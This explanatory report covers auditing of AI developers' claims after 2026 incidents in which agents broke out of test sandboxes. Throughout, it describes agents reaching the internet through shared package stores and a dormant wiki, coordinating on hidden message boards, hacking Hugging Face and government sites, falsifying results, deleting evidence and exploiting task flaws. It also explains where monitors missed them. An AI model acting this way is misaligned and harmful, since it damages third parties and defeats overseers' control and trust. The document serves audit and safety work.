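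Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. OpenAI has admitted that training rewarded some of its agents' cheating, so training may also explain its research model's behaviour. Testing this explanation would require access to that model and to earlier checkpoints from its training.

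## Auditing sandboxes, prompts and monitoring with limited access

After a breach, developers make claims about the test as well as the agents. They may write that the sandbox had no internet access, that the prompt set limits, or that a newer monitor would have stopped the attack. Outsiders can check a few of these claims from public documents, but to check most of them, they need private records or permission to test the developer's systems.

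### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Outsiders who check such claims work with one of four levels of access:

1. Public documents, such as incident reports and published transcripts.
2. Use of the model through an interface, sometimes without its safety filters.
3. Selected private records, usually with interviews of the developer's staff.
4. On-site access close to an employee's, which includes searching internal systems.

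*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. That confidence depends partly on the auditors' access, but also on how long they work, what methods they use and how independent they are.

At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system. They can query several versions of the model and switch its safety classifiers on and off, but they largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they work for months, read samples of logs and information on past incidents, interview staff in several departments and rerun some of the company's own tests. At AAL-3, they work for several years and may examine any system or decision. At AAL-4, they use unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware to try to rule out deliberate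 deception by a well-funded company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that companies could adopt AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 within months, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

| Access | Nearest assurance level | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Below AAL-1 | Anyone reading OpenAI's August report |
| Model through an interface | Part of AAL-1 | Outside tests of a model before its release |
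| Selected records and interviews | AAL-1 to AAL-2 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
| On-site access close to an employee's | AAL-2, or AAL-3 if it lasts for years and excludes nothing | METR at Anthropic from October |

Actual audits fit these levels only loosely. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues read raw chains of thought and interviewed nine researchers, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but they had only six days on site. The records auditors receive can also vary a lot within one level. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, so METR could see where the company's staff had doubts, which transcripts alone would not have shown.

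Labels for on-site access are imprecise. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) calls METR's new access at Anthropic "employee-level", while Anthropic called it "employee-like". Readers can't tell from either phrase whether METR's team can test a firewall or read an evaluation partner's network logs.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing in six days, excluding salaries. The estimates may therefore be too low for an incident with this many transcripts.

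In 2024, before these incidents, Stephen Casper and others argued that black-box access, in which an auditor can query a model but not see inside it, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Casper later co-wrote, includes access to a model's internals at its higher assurance levels. But after a containment breach, the most important missing evidence is often outside the model. An auditor who had the weights of OpenAI's research model but no network records could not have discovered that separate sandboxes shared a package store.

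Auditors can also examine the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's flagship product but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the July attack, but about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Even a perfect evaluation of Sol would have revealed little about that model.

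Auditors with moderate access can still identify a general danger. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested the most capable internal models at four developers, including OpenAI, in February and March 2026, and received private information about how the companies monitored them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Four months later, the agents on OpenAI's message board came fairly close to that description. METR's warning was good, but METR could not identify the specific connection that OpenAI needed to close.

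### Sandboxes

OpenAI's statement that the July agents had no direct internet access was accurate but a poor description of what they could do. An auditor should test the broader claim that nothing the agents could reach offered a way out of the sandbox. That requires the network configuration, logs, connection tests and a list of shared services.

An auditor needs the configuration that applied to the run in question. OpenAI varied its network rules by dataset and workload. An agent with a spreadsheet task on 8 May had no internet access, while an agent in another training run five days later could read web pages through an internal service called WebCache. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to set up their own relay on an outside site. An auditor who read the rules for only one of these workloads could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. The auditor would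 also have needed to ask what an agent could do with a connection that OpenAI had approved.

A connection test is more direct evidence, but a failed connection doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, agents made three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it, at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, and all three failed. An auditor who had made the same attempts would probably have passed the sandbox. About 35 hours later, agents got through. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls, which an auditor would most naturally have tested, stopped it, and it then went through the package store. A useful test therefore needs a tester about as skilled and persistent as the agent, and enough time to try indirect routes.

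Testers should also repeat the test between evaluations. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 left its evaluation partner's environment in January by the same route that Anthropic's research model used in a later incident. The earliest incident that Anthropic reported in July dates from April, so the route was open on two occasions at least two months apart. Someone who had traced the January connection could have closed the route before the later incident.

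Auditors can easily overlook shared services because each sandbox can look sound when examined alone. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the package store, and in May the agents used them to build their first message board. They exploited no flaw, so a scan for software vulnerabilities would have missed it. An auditor has to test whether one agent can write something that another can read.

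The auditor also needs to know what earlier runs left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that previous agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to become administrators again. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Comparing a list of administrators with a list of staff takes minutes and could have revealed the break-in, though it would not have prevented it.

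Logs can show whether a suspected route was ever used, if the agents could not change them. At OpenAI, resets of the agents' machines had erased parts of many transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Network logs fill some of these gaps but can attribute activity to the wrong source. When an agent sends a request through a package store, the log at the edge of the network shows the store's address, so the auditor needs the store's own records to find out which agent was responsible.

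Even with all this evidence, an auditor can miss an undiscovered flaw, an environment missing from the developer's list, or a setting that changes after the audit. The auditor should therefore state which environments and dates the finding covers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. For a sandbox, replacing a shared service or giving agents a new tool should require another test.

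### Prompts and tasks

Developers often cite an agent's prompt as evidence that they set limits. To check this, an auditor needs the exact text of everything the agent received at the start, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions. A summary isn't enough, because a prompt can restrict the agent's method without restricting its targets, and a summary might leave that out.

OpenAI has not published the prompt for the July runs. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the transcripts, reported that the prompt told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Those instructions restrict how an agent may solve the task, but readers still don't know whether the prompt named any systems as off limits. OpenAI says its evaluations of research models generally use "lightweight, generic" system prompts, which suggests that the system prompt contained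 little about boundaries.

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named no permitted targets. An auditor who had only the text might have mistaken the false statement that there was no internet access for a safeguard. Auditors should list every factual statement in the prompt and test each one against the real network.

The opening prompt is also only part of what an agent reads. OpenAI's agents received requests and assignments from other agents on the message board and may have treated them as instructions. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the software twice compacted the transcript, shortening earlier material to make room for more. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, the model almost never acknowledged a real-world impact just before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time immediately after it. Explaining a particular action therefore requires the text that the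 model had in its context at that moment.

An auditor who can use the model can learn much more from the exact prompt by running it many times, with and without a list of permitted targets, and counting how often the agent strays. This works only if the developer switches off the filters that would otherwise block a hacking task. The model must also still be usable, but OpenAI has deactivated its research model.

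The best evidence that a task had a solution is a reference solution that somebody has run in the actual test environment. An outsider can also have a model attempt the task. If the model succeeds by the intended method, the task is possible, but repeated failures don't prove that it is impossible. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks, for example, are probably a mixture of impossible and very hard ones.

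Developers may not know how a challenge was meant to be solved. Anthropic is still unsure whether uploading a package under the missing name was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 challenge, though it finds this plausible. The evaluation partner built the challenge, so an auditor would have to ask the partner. If this was the intended solution, the model was meant to publish malicious software somewhere, and the test was safe only if the package index was fake.

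A reference solution can also become useless partway through a run, as it did when Opus 4.6 accidentally disconnected its own target. The auditor should check whether the target was still working when the agent started looking elsewhere.

### Monitoring

A company can truthfully say that it monitors its agents' reasoning even if it didn't monitor the run that went wrong. OpenAI had long used chain-of-thought monitors, but mostly on its internal coding agents and not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. The auditor should ask for the monitor's output on the specific run, including the harmless parts, because an empty list of alerts looks the same whether nothing suspicious happened or nobody switched the monitor on.

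Coverage means both the share of runs a monitor reads and how much of each run it reads. OpenAI's auto-review system, for example, checks only tool calls that need elevated permissions. A monitor may also read a record that an agent has altered. OpenAI wrote that it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Yet Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one in those transcripts. An auditor could settle this by comparing what the monitor received with a log from a machine outside the agents' control.

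A monitoring system includes the people who receive its alerts. An audit of OpenAI's monitoring software alone would have recorded the alert of 27 June as a success, although the on-call staff let the run continue. For each incident, the auditor needs to know when the agent acted, when the monitor flagged the action, when a person learned of it and when the run stopped. Companies can choose to report the interval between whichever two of these times makes them look best. OpenAI's new goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced", so any delay before the monitor flags the activity doesn't count toward the 30 minutes.

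Interviews can establish why staff made a decision, though people remember their reasons differently after a bad outcome. With on-site access, an auditor could run an unannounced drill by planting a harmless event that should trigger an alert and timing the response. A drill tests one kind of event on one day, so a good result on a Tuesday afternoon is weak evidence of how staff would respond early on a Saturday, when the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began.

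The table below covers common claims at each of the four levels of access. Each entry assumes a cooperative developer and a competent auditor.

| Claim | Public documents | Model through an interface | Selected records and interviews | On-site access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route led from the sandbox to the internet | Can reveal contradictions, but not test the claim | Cannot test | Can check the settings and logs supplied | Can test connections from every machine |
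| Agents could not communicate through shared services | Cannot test | Cannot test | Can look for messages in the logs supplied | Can test each shared service |
| The prompt defined the permitted targets | Can check if the developer publishes the exact text | Can measure how the model responds to a known text | Can check the runs supplied | Can check every run |
| The task had a solution | Can check a published solution | Can prove it by solving a public task, but not disprove it | Can read the reference solution | Can run the solution in the real environment |
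| A monitor covered the run | Cannot test | Cannot test | Can check the monitor's output for the runs supplied | Can match the list of all runs with the monitor's output |
| Staff received the alert and acted quickly | Can compare the times published | Cannot test | Can compare alert records with interviews | Can also run an unannounced drill |
| A newer monitor would have caught the breach | Can try other monitors on a published transcript | Can test the monitor if the interface includes it | Can replay the transcripts supplied | Can replay a random sample, including harmless runs |

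Auditors can use access to the model to learn how an agent tends to behave, but not what network it was on or who was monitoring it, so this access helps less than people might expect.

### Whether newer monitors would have caught the breaches

OpenAI and Anthropic have both claimed that their current monitors would have caught their 2026 breaches. A developer can test such a claim with a replay. It runs a monitor that was not in use during the breach on the recorded transcript and counts what the monitor flags.

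OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI published no test alongside the claim. It did not give the number of transcripts, the alert threshold or the false alarm rate.

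OpenAI's claim of "more than a day" of warning is also vague. Agents reached the internet more than three days before they first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, so a monitor that flagged the first connection should have given much more than a day's warning. If OpenAI meant a monitor that flagged an agent finding Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July, the warning would have come 19 hours before agents obtained the first secrets and 30 hours before they ran the first command on a server. "More than a day" would then be right only if the breach began with the command. OpenAI could resolve this by saying which action would have triggered the alert and which it counts as the breach.

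The alert of 27 June shows that a page would not necessarily have stopped anything. When OpenAI reviewed past runs, it also used hindsight to improve its detection of the behaviour seen in July. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it, so success is much weaker evidence that the monitor works.

False alarms matter because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly paged staff on about one in every 1,000 runs, 30,000 runs would produce about 30 false pages. At up to half an hour each, investigating them would take up to 15 hours. People who spend that much time on false alarms may start to take real ones less seriously.

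OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review. It wrote in one passage of its technical report that the system would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout", and in another "a multitude" of them. The first claim is much stronger, because agents took thousands of actions and a multitude could be less than half of the dangerous ones. OpenAI did not say how many runs it tested.

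Anthropic published far more detail. It replayed its first three incidents, but not the January one, through several systems. Its cyber classifiers block requests for help with hacking. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool, reviews proposed actions before they run. The offline monitor scans transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage, and passes what it flags through a further filter.

| System | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Research model |
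|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Caught; flagged over 40% of turns | Caught; flagged over 40% of turns | Caught; flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Caught; denied 66% of actions | Caught; denied 55% of actions | Mostly missed; denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught, but only from the model's own comments on the harm |

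Anthropic also wrote that its newer live monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, "reliably" catch the behaviour, but it gave no figures for them.

The cyber classifiers' perfect score is weak evidence that they can detect a breach. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise, and flagged many actions from before the models reached the internet, so they would have prevented the breaches by stopping the tests. OpenAI's statement that its own classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym runs has the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues thought those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions, but this was outside their scope and they did not test it.

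Auto mode and the offline monitor each caught two of the three incidents, and each missed a different one. Anthropic suggests that auto mode let the research model continue because its attack looked unusually similar to an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. The offline monitor missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have helped in that case, but the monitor would then have missed the research model, because it flagged nothing in that model's actions or their results.

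A monitor can also detect an incident too late to prevent it. The research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, and the offline monitor relied on the model's remarks about the harm. An alert at that point would have helped Anthropic notify the victim but not protect it.

Whether a monitor catches an incident also depends on the alert rule. The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions, so a flag rate of around 1% means roughly 19 flagged actions. A company that investigates every flag might have found the incident. Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed it at this rate, and an auditor would need the exact alert rule to check that judgment.

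### What two catches out of three are worth

Two out of three sounds like a catch rate of 67%, but three incidents are too few to establish any rate. Suppose that a monitor catches each breach independently with probability *p*. A standard 95% interval for *p* runs between two values. At the lower one, the monitor would have only a 2.5% chance of catching at least two of the three:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.094

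At the upper one, it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching two or fewer:

1 − *p*³ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.992

The true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Using auto mode and the offline monitor together would have caught all three incidents, but three out of three still gives an interval of 29% to 100%. A monitor would have to catch 36 out of 36 breaches to raise the lower limit above 90%.

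Even these wide intervals are somewhat optimistic, because they are calculated as if the incidents were a random sample of the breaches a monitor will face. All three came from one evaluation partner. Anthropic also found them by having Claude search old transcripts, so the test was less likely to include breaches that Claude models are bad at recognising. The offline monitor also runs on a Claude model and may miss the same kinds of breach.

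Replays have another limitation when the monitor can block actions. If auto mode had denied an early step, Mythos 5 would have done something else, and the rest of the transcript would have been different. The 66% figure therefore measures how often auto mode flagged recorded runs that blocking would have changed. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from some of the blocked actions, and the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. However, Anthropic wrote that it had not tested enough to know how often the model would eventually succeed.

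Anthropic could get a much better estimate from its simulated hacking test, in which Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 123 of 150 runs (82%). If a monitor caught two-thirds of those 123, the interval would narrow to about 58% to 75%. Because the runs were simulated, a monitor's dismissal of them would be more justified than it was in the real incident, but the results would still show whether the monitor's mistakes were common or rare in that setting.

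An outside auditor should choose the transcripts for such a test, include harmless runs that resemble breaches, and reserve some breaches that the monitor's developers have never seen. The auditor should also set the alert rule before seeing the results. Outsiders can already run any monitor on the published Mythos 5 transcript, though a single transcript mostly helps show how a monitor fails.

### Samples, attestations and data rooms

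A developer that chooses which records to hand over can mislead an auditor even if every record is genuine. It can also do so by accident, as OpenAI did when its first keyword search captured only about 30% of the agents' activity on the attack. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-2 audit can detect a company's selective use of favourable test results, but not problems in systems the auditors did not sample.

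The auditor should first ask for a complete index, with a count of runs, environments and dates, and draw the sample from it. Even a random sample can miss a single open connection. If a developer has 200 test environments and one of them is open, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Software can test all 200 for simple connections, so there is little reason to sample for that test. A sample drawn from the index can't include an environment that the index leaves out. The auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the index with records the developer keeps for another purpose, such as logs of computing use.

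Some facts are impractical to verify, so auditors rely on attestations, which are formal statements by the company that something is true. For example, OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, which is hard to check because a careful omission might leave no evidence. Financial auditors also collect written statements from management, but do not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own.

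An attestation is most useful when it is specific enough to be proved false. "We found no evidence of other access" commits a company to very little. A named executive could instead state that the company had supplied every transcript from a particular test between two dates, and list the monitors that were off. A missing transcript found later would prove the statement false.

Secure data rooms address developers' reasonable worry that an auditor might leak their secrets. In company takeovers, a buyer's "clean team", which stays out of commercial decisions, often examines confidential files in a "clean room", a separate physical or digital space. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work, company-issued devices and nondisclosure agreements with penalties. They also want the environment to prevent the developer from watching or influencing the auditor's tests, because a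 developer that knows the tests can prepare for them.

Some of this auditing could eventually run on special hardware. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested PySyft, software that lets two parties run an evaluation without revealing their confidential material to each other. So far, they have used it only on small systems that are not in production.

A data room protects the records in it but does not ensure that they are the right ones. OpenAI's first 285 or so transcripts would have been an incomplete sample even in a secure data room. The auditors should keep a list of every request and refusal. They should also be free to publish totals, such as the number of environments tested, without exposing the records.

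### Standards for auditors

When a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as auditing standards in finance allow. For example, an auditor who could not see the firewall settings would have to report the claim about the sandbox as unverified. This is stricter than usual practice in AI. In METR's pilot risk assessment, any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information.

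A developer may have a legitimate reason to refuse an auditor's request, such as protecting customers' data or the details of a vulnerability that its supplier has not yet fixed. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose independent mediation when the developer and auditor disagree. But the developer should have to explain its refusal, since readers of the audit cannot judge evidence they don't know exists.

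Brundage and colleagues also make independence requirements stricter at each level. Auditors at AAL-1 would disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also need accreditation, more than one source of income and a waiting period before moving between an auditor and a developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. METR's incident work already meets the payment condition, but no oversight body has checked its report on OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating one similar to the American board that oversees auditors of public companies.

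These proposals come partly from people who would do the audits. Three of the paper's authors worked at METR, and others worked at organisations that test AI systems. They would benefit if developers had to commission more audits, though the rules on payment and oversight would also constrain them. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

Auditors need the right skills as well as independence. The investigators at OpenAI were well qualified to study the agents' reasoning, but testing a sandbox requires network engineers, and judging an emergency response requires people who have run one. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

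Even with more access, people can still disagree about what the evidence means. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were still significantly uncertain. Evidence about a model's motives will often be similarly ambiguous. It is much easier to establish whether a test machine could reach the internet on a particular day, and an auditor with the right access should be able to do so.

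## Checking the account against victims' logs and public traces

Agents that reach real systems leave records on machines their developer doesn't control. Victims keep logs, wikis keep edit histories, and web archives keep copies of pages. Outsiders can compare these records with the developer's account without the developer's permission. After the Hugging Face incident, volunteers and research groups did this and found episodes that OpenAI had not made public.

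### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July 2026, a month before OpenAI's report. The first action it recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last was at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600 and groups into about 6,280 clusters. Neither the action total nor the cluster total is a count of break-ins.

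Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, though the agents still opened one secret object that held 136 keys. A victim's log can be the only public source for blocked attempts like these.

Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the intrusion lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Someone estimating how long customers' data was exposed needs the shorter figure. On 30 July, Hugging Face also softened its description of five customer datasets the agents had accessed. It now says only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark, not that they contained the answers.

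The timeline is good evidence of when the agents acted and what they touched, but its reassuring findings are more limited. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database on the servers it examined. It also found no unauthorised software change that reached users, though the agents did obtain the permissions needed to make such changes.

The logs cannot show what instructions the agents had, which model was acting or why. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. He inferred from this that they were being cautious. Hugging Face also inferred that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, who could read the chain of thought, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Both aims would lead an agent to open much the same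 files.

### Comparing the two timelines

A reader can compare a victim's timeline with a developer's by putting both in the same time zone and looking for an event that appears in both. The reader can then list the events that only one side recorded and ask whether the other side could have seen them.

| Date (UTC) | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's timeline | Likely reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
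| 26 May | Not covered | Agents wrote to Hugging Face through other people's accounts | Hugging Face's timeline starts in July |
| 8 July | Not covered | Agents reached the internet at 00:06 | Hugging Face could not see this |
| 9 July | First action at 02:28; full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 | Agents took over an application run by a Modal customer | No gap; probably the same event |
| 11 July | Agents entered production systems | Agents obtained secrets at 04:38 and ran a command at 16:07 | No gap |
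| 13 July | Last action at 14:14 | Agents copied source code in the first hour | No gap |
| 19 July | Not covered | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face could not see this |

The most interesting gap in the victim's records is the activity of 26 May, because it happened on Hugging Face's own platform. An agent using valid credentials looks much like the account's owner, so the victim may never notice it. In this case, the developer's records supplied the missing information.

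The two accounts agree well on the days of the attack. This is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent accounts would be, because OpenAI published its technical report after Hugging Face's timeline and the companies had been working together on the investigation. Their totals cannot be used to check each other, because OpenAI counted the servers on which agents ran code, whereas Hugging Face counted actions.

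### The request for the agents' traces

In late July, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, or transcripts, and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI replied that outside advisers were taking part in a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and that a technical report would follow within weeks. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not publicly agree to either request. The traces matter more than the money for checking OpenAI's account, because outsiders could learn what the agents had been told to do only from the traces. In August, the public received only selected quotations from them.

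Outsiders then found some traces on the open web. At first the agents could load web pages but not send data, so they stored fragments of code in almost a million addresses at a link-shortening service. Staff at the startup Parse found one chain of these links while investigating agents' attempts to use the company's product. They and several other researchers decoded more than 80,000 payloads, which are the scripts and data that the fragments formed when joined. They published the payloads on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

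Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but confirmed that the payloads duplicated ones it already had from its own investigation. This is strong evidence that the traces are genuine, because the two groups recovered the payloads separately.

The payloads also contain details that neither company had made public. Agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test and tried to delete evidence of their actions, which doesn't fit well with Carreira's impression of caution. So victims also omit details from their accounts, sometimes for good security reasons. A payload shows what an agent tried to run, but the victim's logs are usually needed to establish whether it ran and what it achieved.

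The links had been public for more than two months and included Hugging Face's access keys. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so the damage was probably limited. But OpenAI had the transcripts of agents that created such links, so it was in a better position than a startup to find them.

### The German wiki

The public wiki that OpenAI left out of its August report was DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this wiki. Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale Collective wrote the report with three co-authors. Fortune (2026) reported more than 15,000 edits, and other outlets reported nearly 17,000. The counts probably differ because they include different sites and edits. All the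 counts may be slightly low because some short edits and deleted pages cannot be recovered.

The agents had ordinary research tasks, usually a timed series of five questions to answer using the web. They were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but the wiki's old software accepted edits through what looked like a request to read a page. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that about 13,000 of the edits came in the week from 16 June. Agents shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

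The edit history shows what the agents posted and when, but not their prompts or chain of thought. Von Arx and her co-authors could not tell whether the runs were for training or testing.

They attributed the posts to OpenAI on several grounds. About half of the user names suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Business Today (2026). About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI uses heavily (ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*). Neither clue is strong by itself, since anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many customers. The visits from OpenAI-related addresses, which began on 21 June, are further evidence. They don't prove that OpenAI ran the agents, but few other people had a reason to read a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

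Von Arx and her co-authors think OpenAI probably intervened, because the agents mostly stopped editing the day after the first of those visits. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* rightly points out that the timing alone does not establish this. The runs might have been due to end anyway, and some agents came back on 1 and 2 July.

The visits on 26 June are harder to explain away. That day, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki, four days after the main activity had ended. An address is not necessarily a person, but this looks like a group of staff studying what had happened. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue. If the two groups had shared what they knew, the decision might have been different. A reader can see this sequence only by comparing the outside record with OpenAI's timeline.

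### Reuters' account and OpenAI's denial

The day the wiki report came out, Reuters cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said some investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison, who quotes both sides, calls this denial quite narrow. It does not address when officials knew or whether anyone outside the legal team resisted a wider inquiry.

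Readers cannot check anonymous sources, and "weeks" suggests a later date than 21 June. Both dates could be right if the staff who found the wiki in June did not tell senior officials until the summer. Visitor logs cannot settle this because they don't record who read a page or whom that person told.

OpenAI promised to publish within weeks a framework for disclosing such events, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that the deadlines in the EU code of practice do not cover such events.

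### Transluce's dataset

The wiki report prompted others to look for more traces. By 10 September, a group of volunteers had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most of the finds were small and the volunteers could not say which company was responsible (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)).

Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, found a much larger set on urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for a user and keeps a public record of the result. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers released tens of thousands of queries that agents apparently sent through the service to get around limits on their internet access.

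The earliest fairly clear case dates from 6 March 2026, more than six weeks before the earliest message OpenAI has reported in its package store. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a custom program into a web address. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same technique. They had many of the same targets as the wiki agents, and their number fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity.

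The evidence from November 2025 is much weaker. The records show bursts of attempts to retrieve theme park statistics and Thai government data. These attempts were less sophisticated and could have come from an ordinary script. Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were responsible. They suggest that agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but say the data do not prove it.

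The dataset also contains three attempts in May and June to hack data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any succeeded, but warned that agents could have used private scans or other routes.

That warning was justified, because someone who had only the public traces would have underestimated what happened. On the day Transluce published, the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia said an agent had gained access to non-public information. The announcement probably overlaps with Transluce's finding, though it covered more than one site.

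Three days later, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed unauthorised access to websites at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Commerce Department. The agencies said no private data was exposed. None of these confirmations establishes who ran the agents in March or November.

After a 48-hour investigation using public data, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, reported that agents had got into staging environments, the test versions of websites. The investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible. Their initial findings listed 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September, though most of the data collected was public (Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software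 attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

In November, Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI to assess the company's alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The agreement is no reason to doubt the September dataset, which predates it and which anyone can download. Readers may want to consider the agreement when they judge Transluce's later work on OpenAI.

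### Working out who ran the agents

Lemieux and Abouzeid separate evidence about who acted from evidence about why. Public traces are usually weak evidence of either, but researchers can combine clues to make a reasonable case about who the operator was.

On 17 June, a US Department of Education website received a burst of more than 200,000 requests. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found them in a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages. The requests matched a question about bullying and school counsellors in four states from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark. The match is fairly convincing evidence of the agents' task, but it doesn't identify the operator, because anyone can run a public benchmark. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the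 benchmark question. The tag suggests that the operator was OpenAI, though in principle another operator could have written it.

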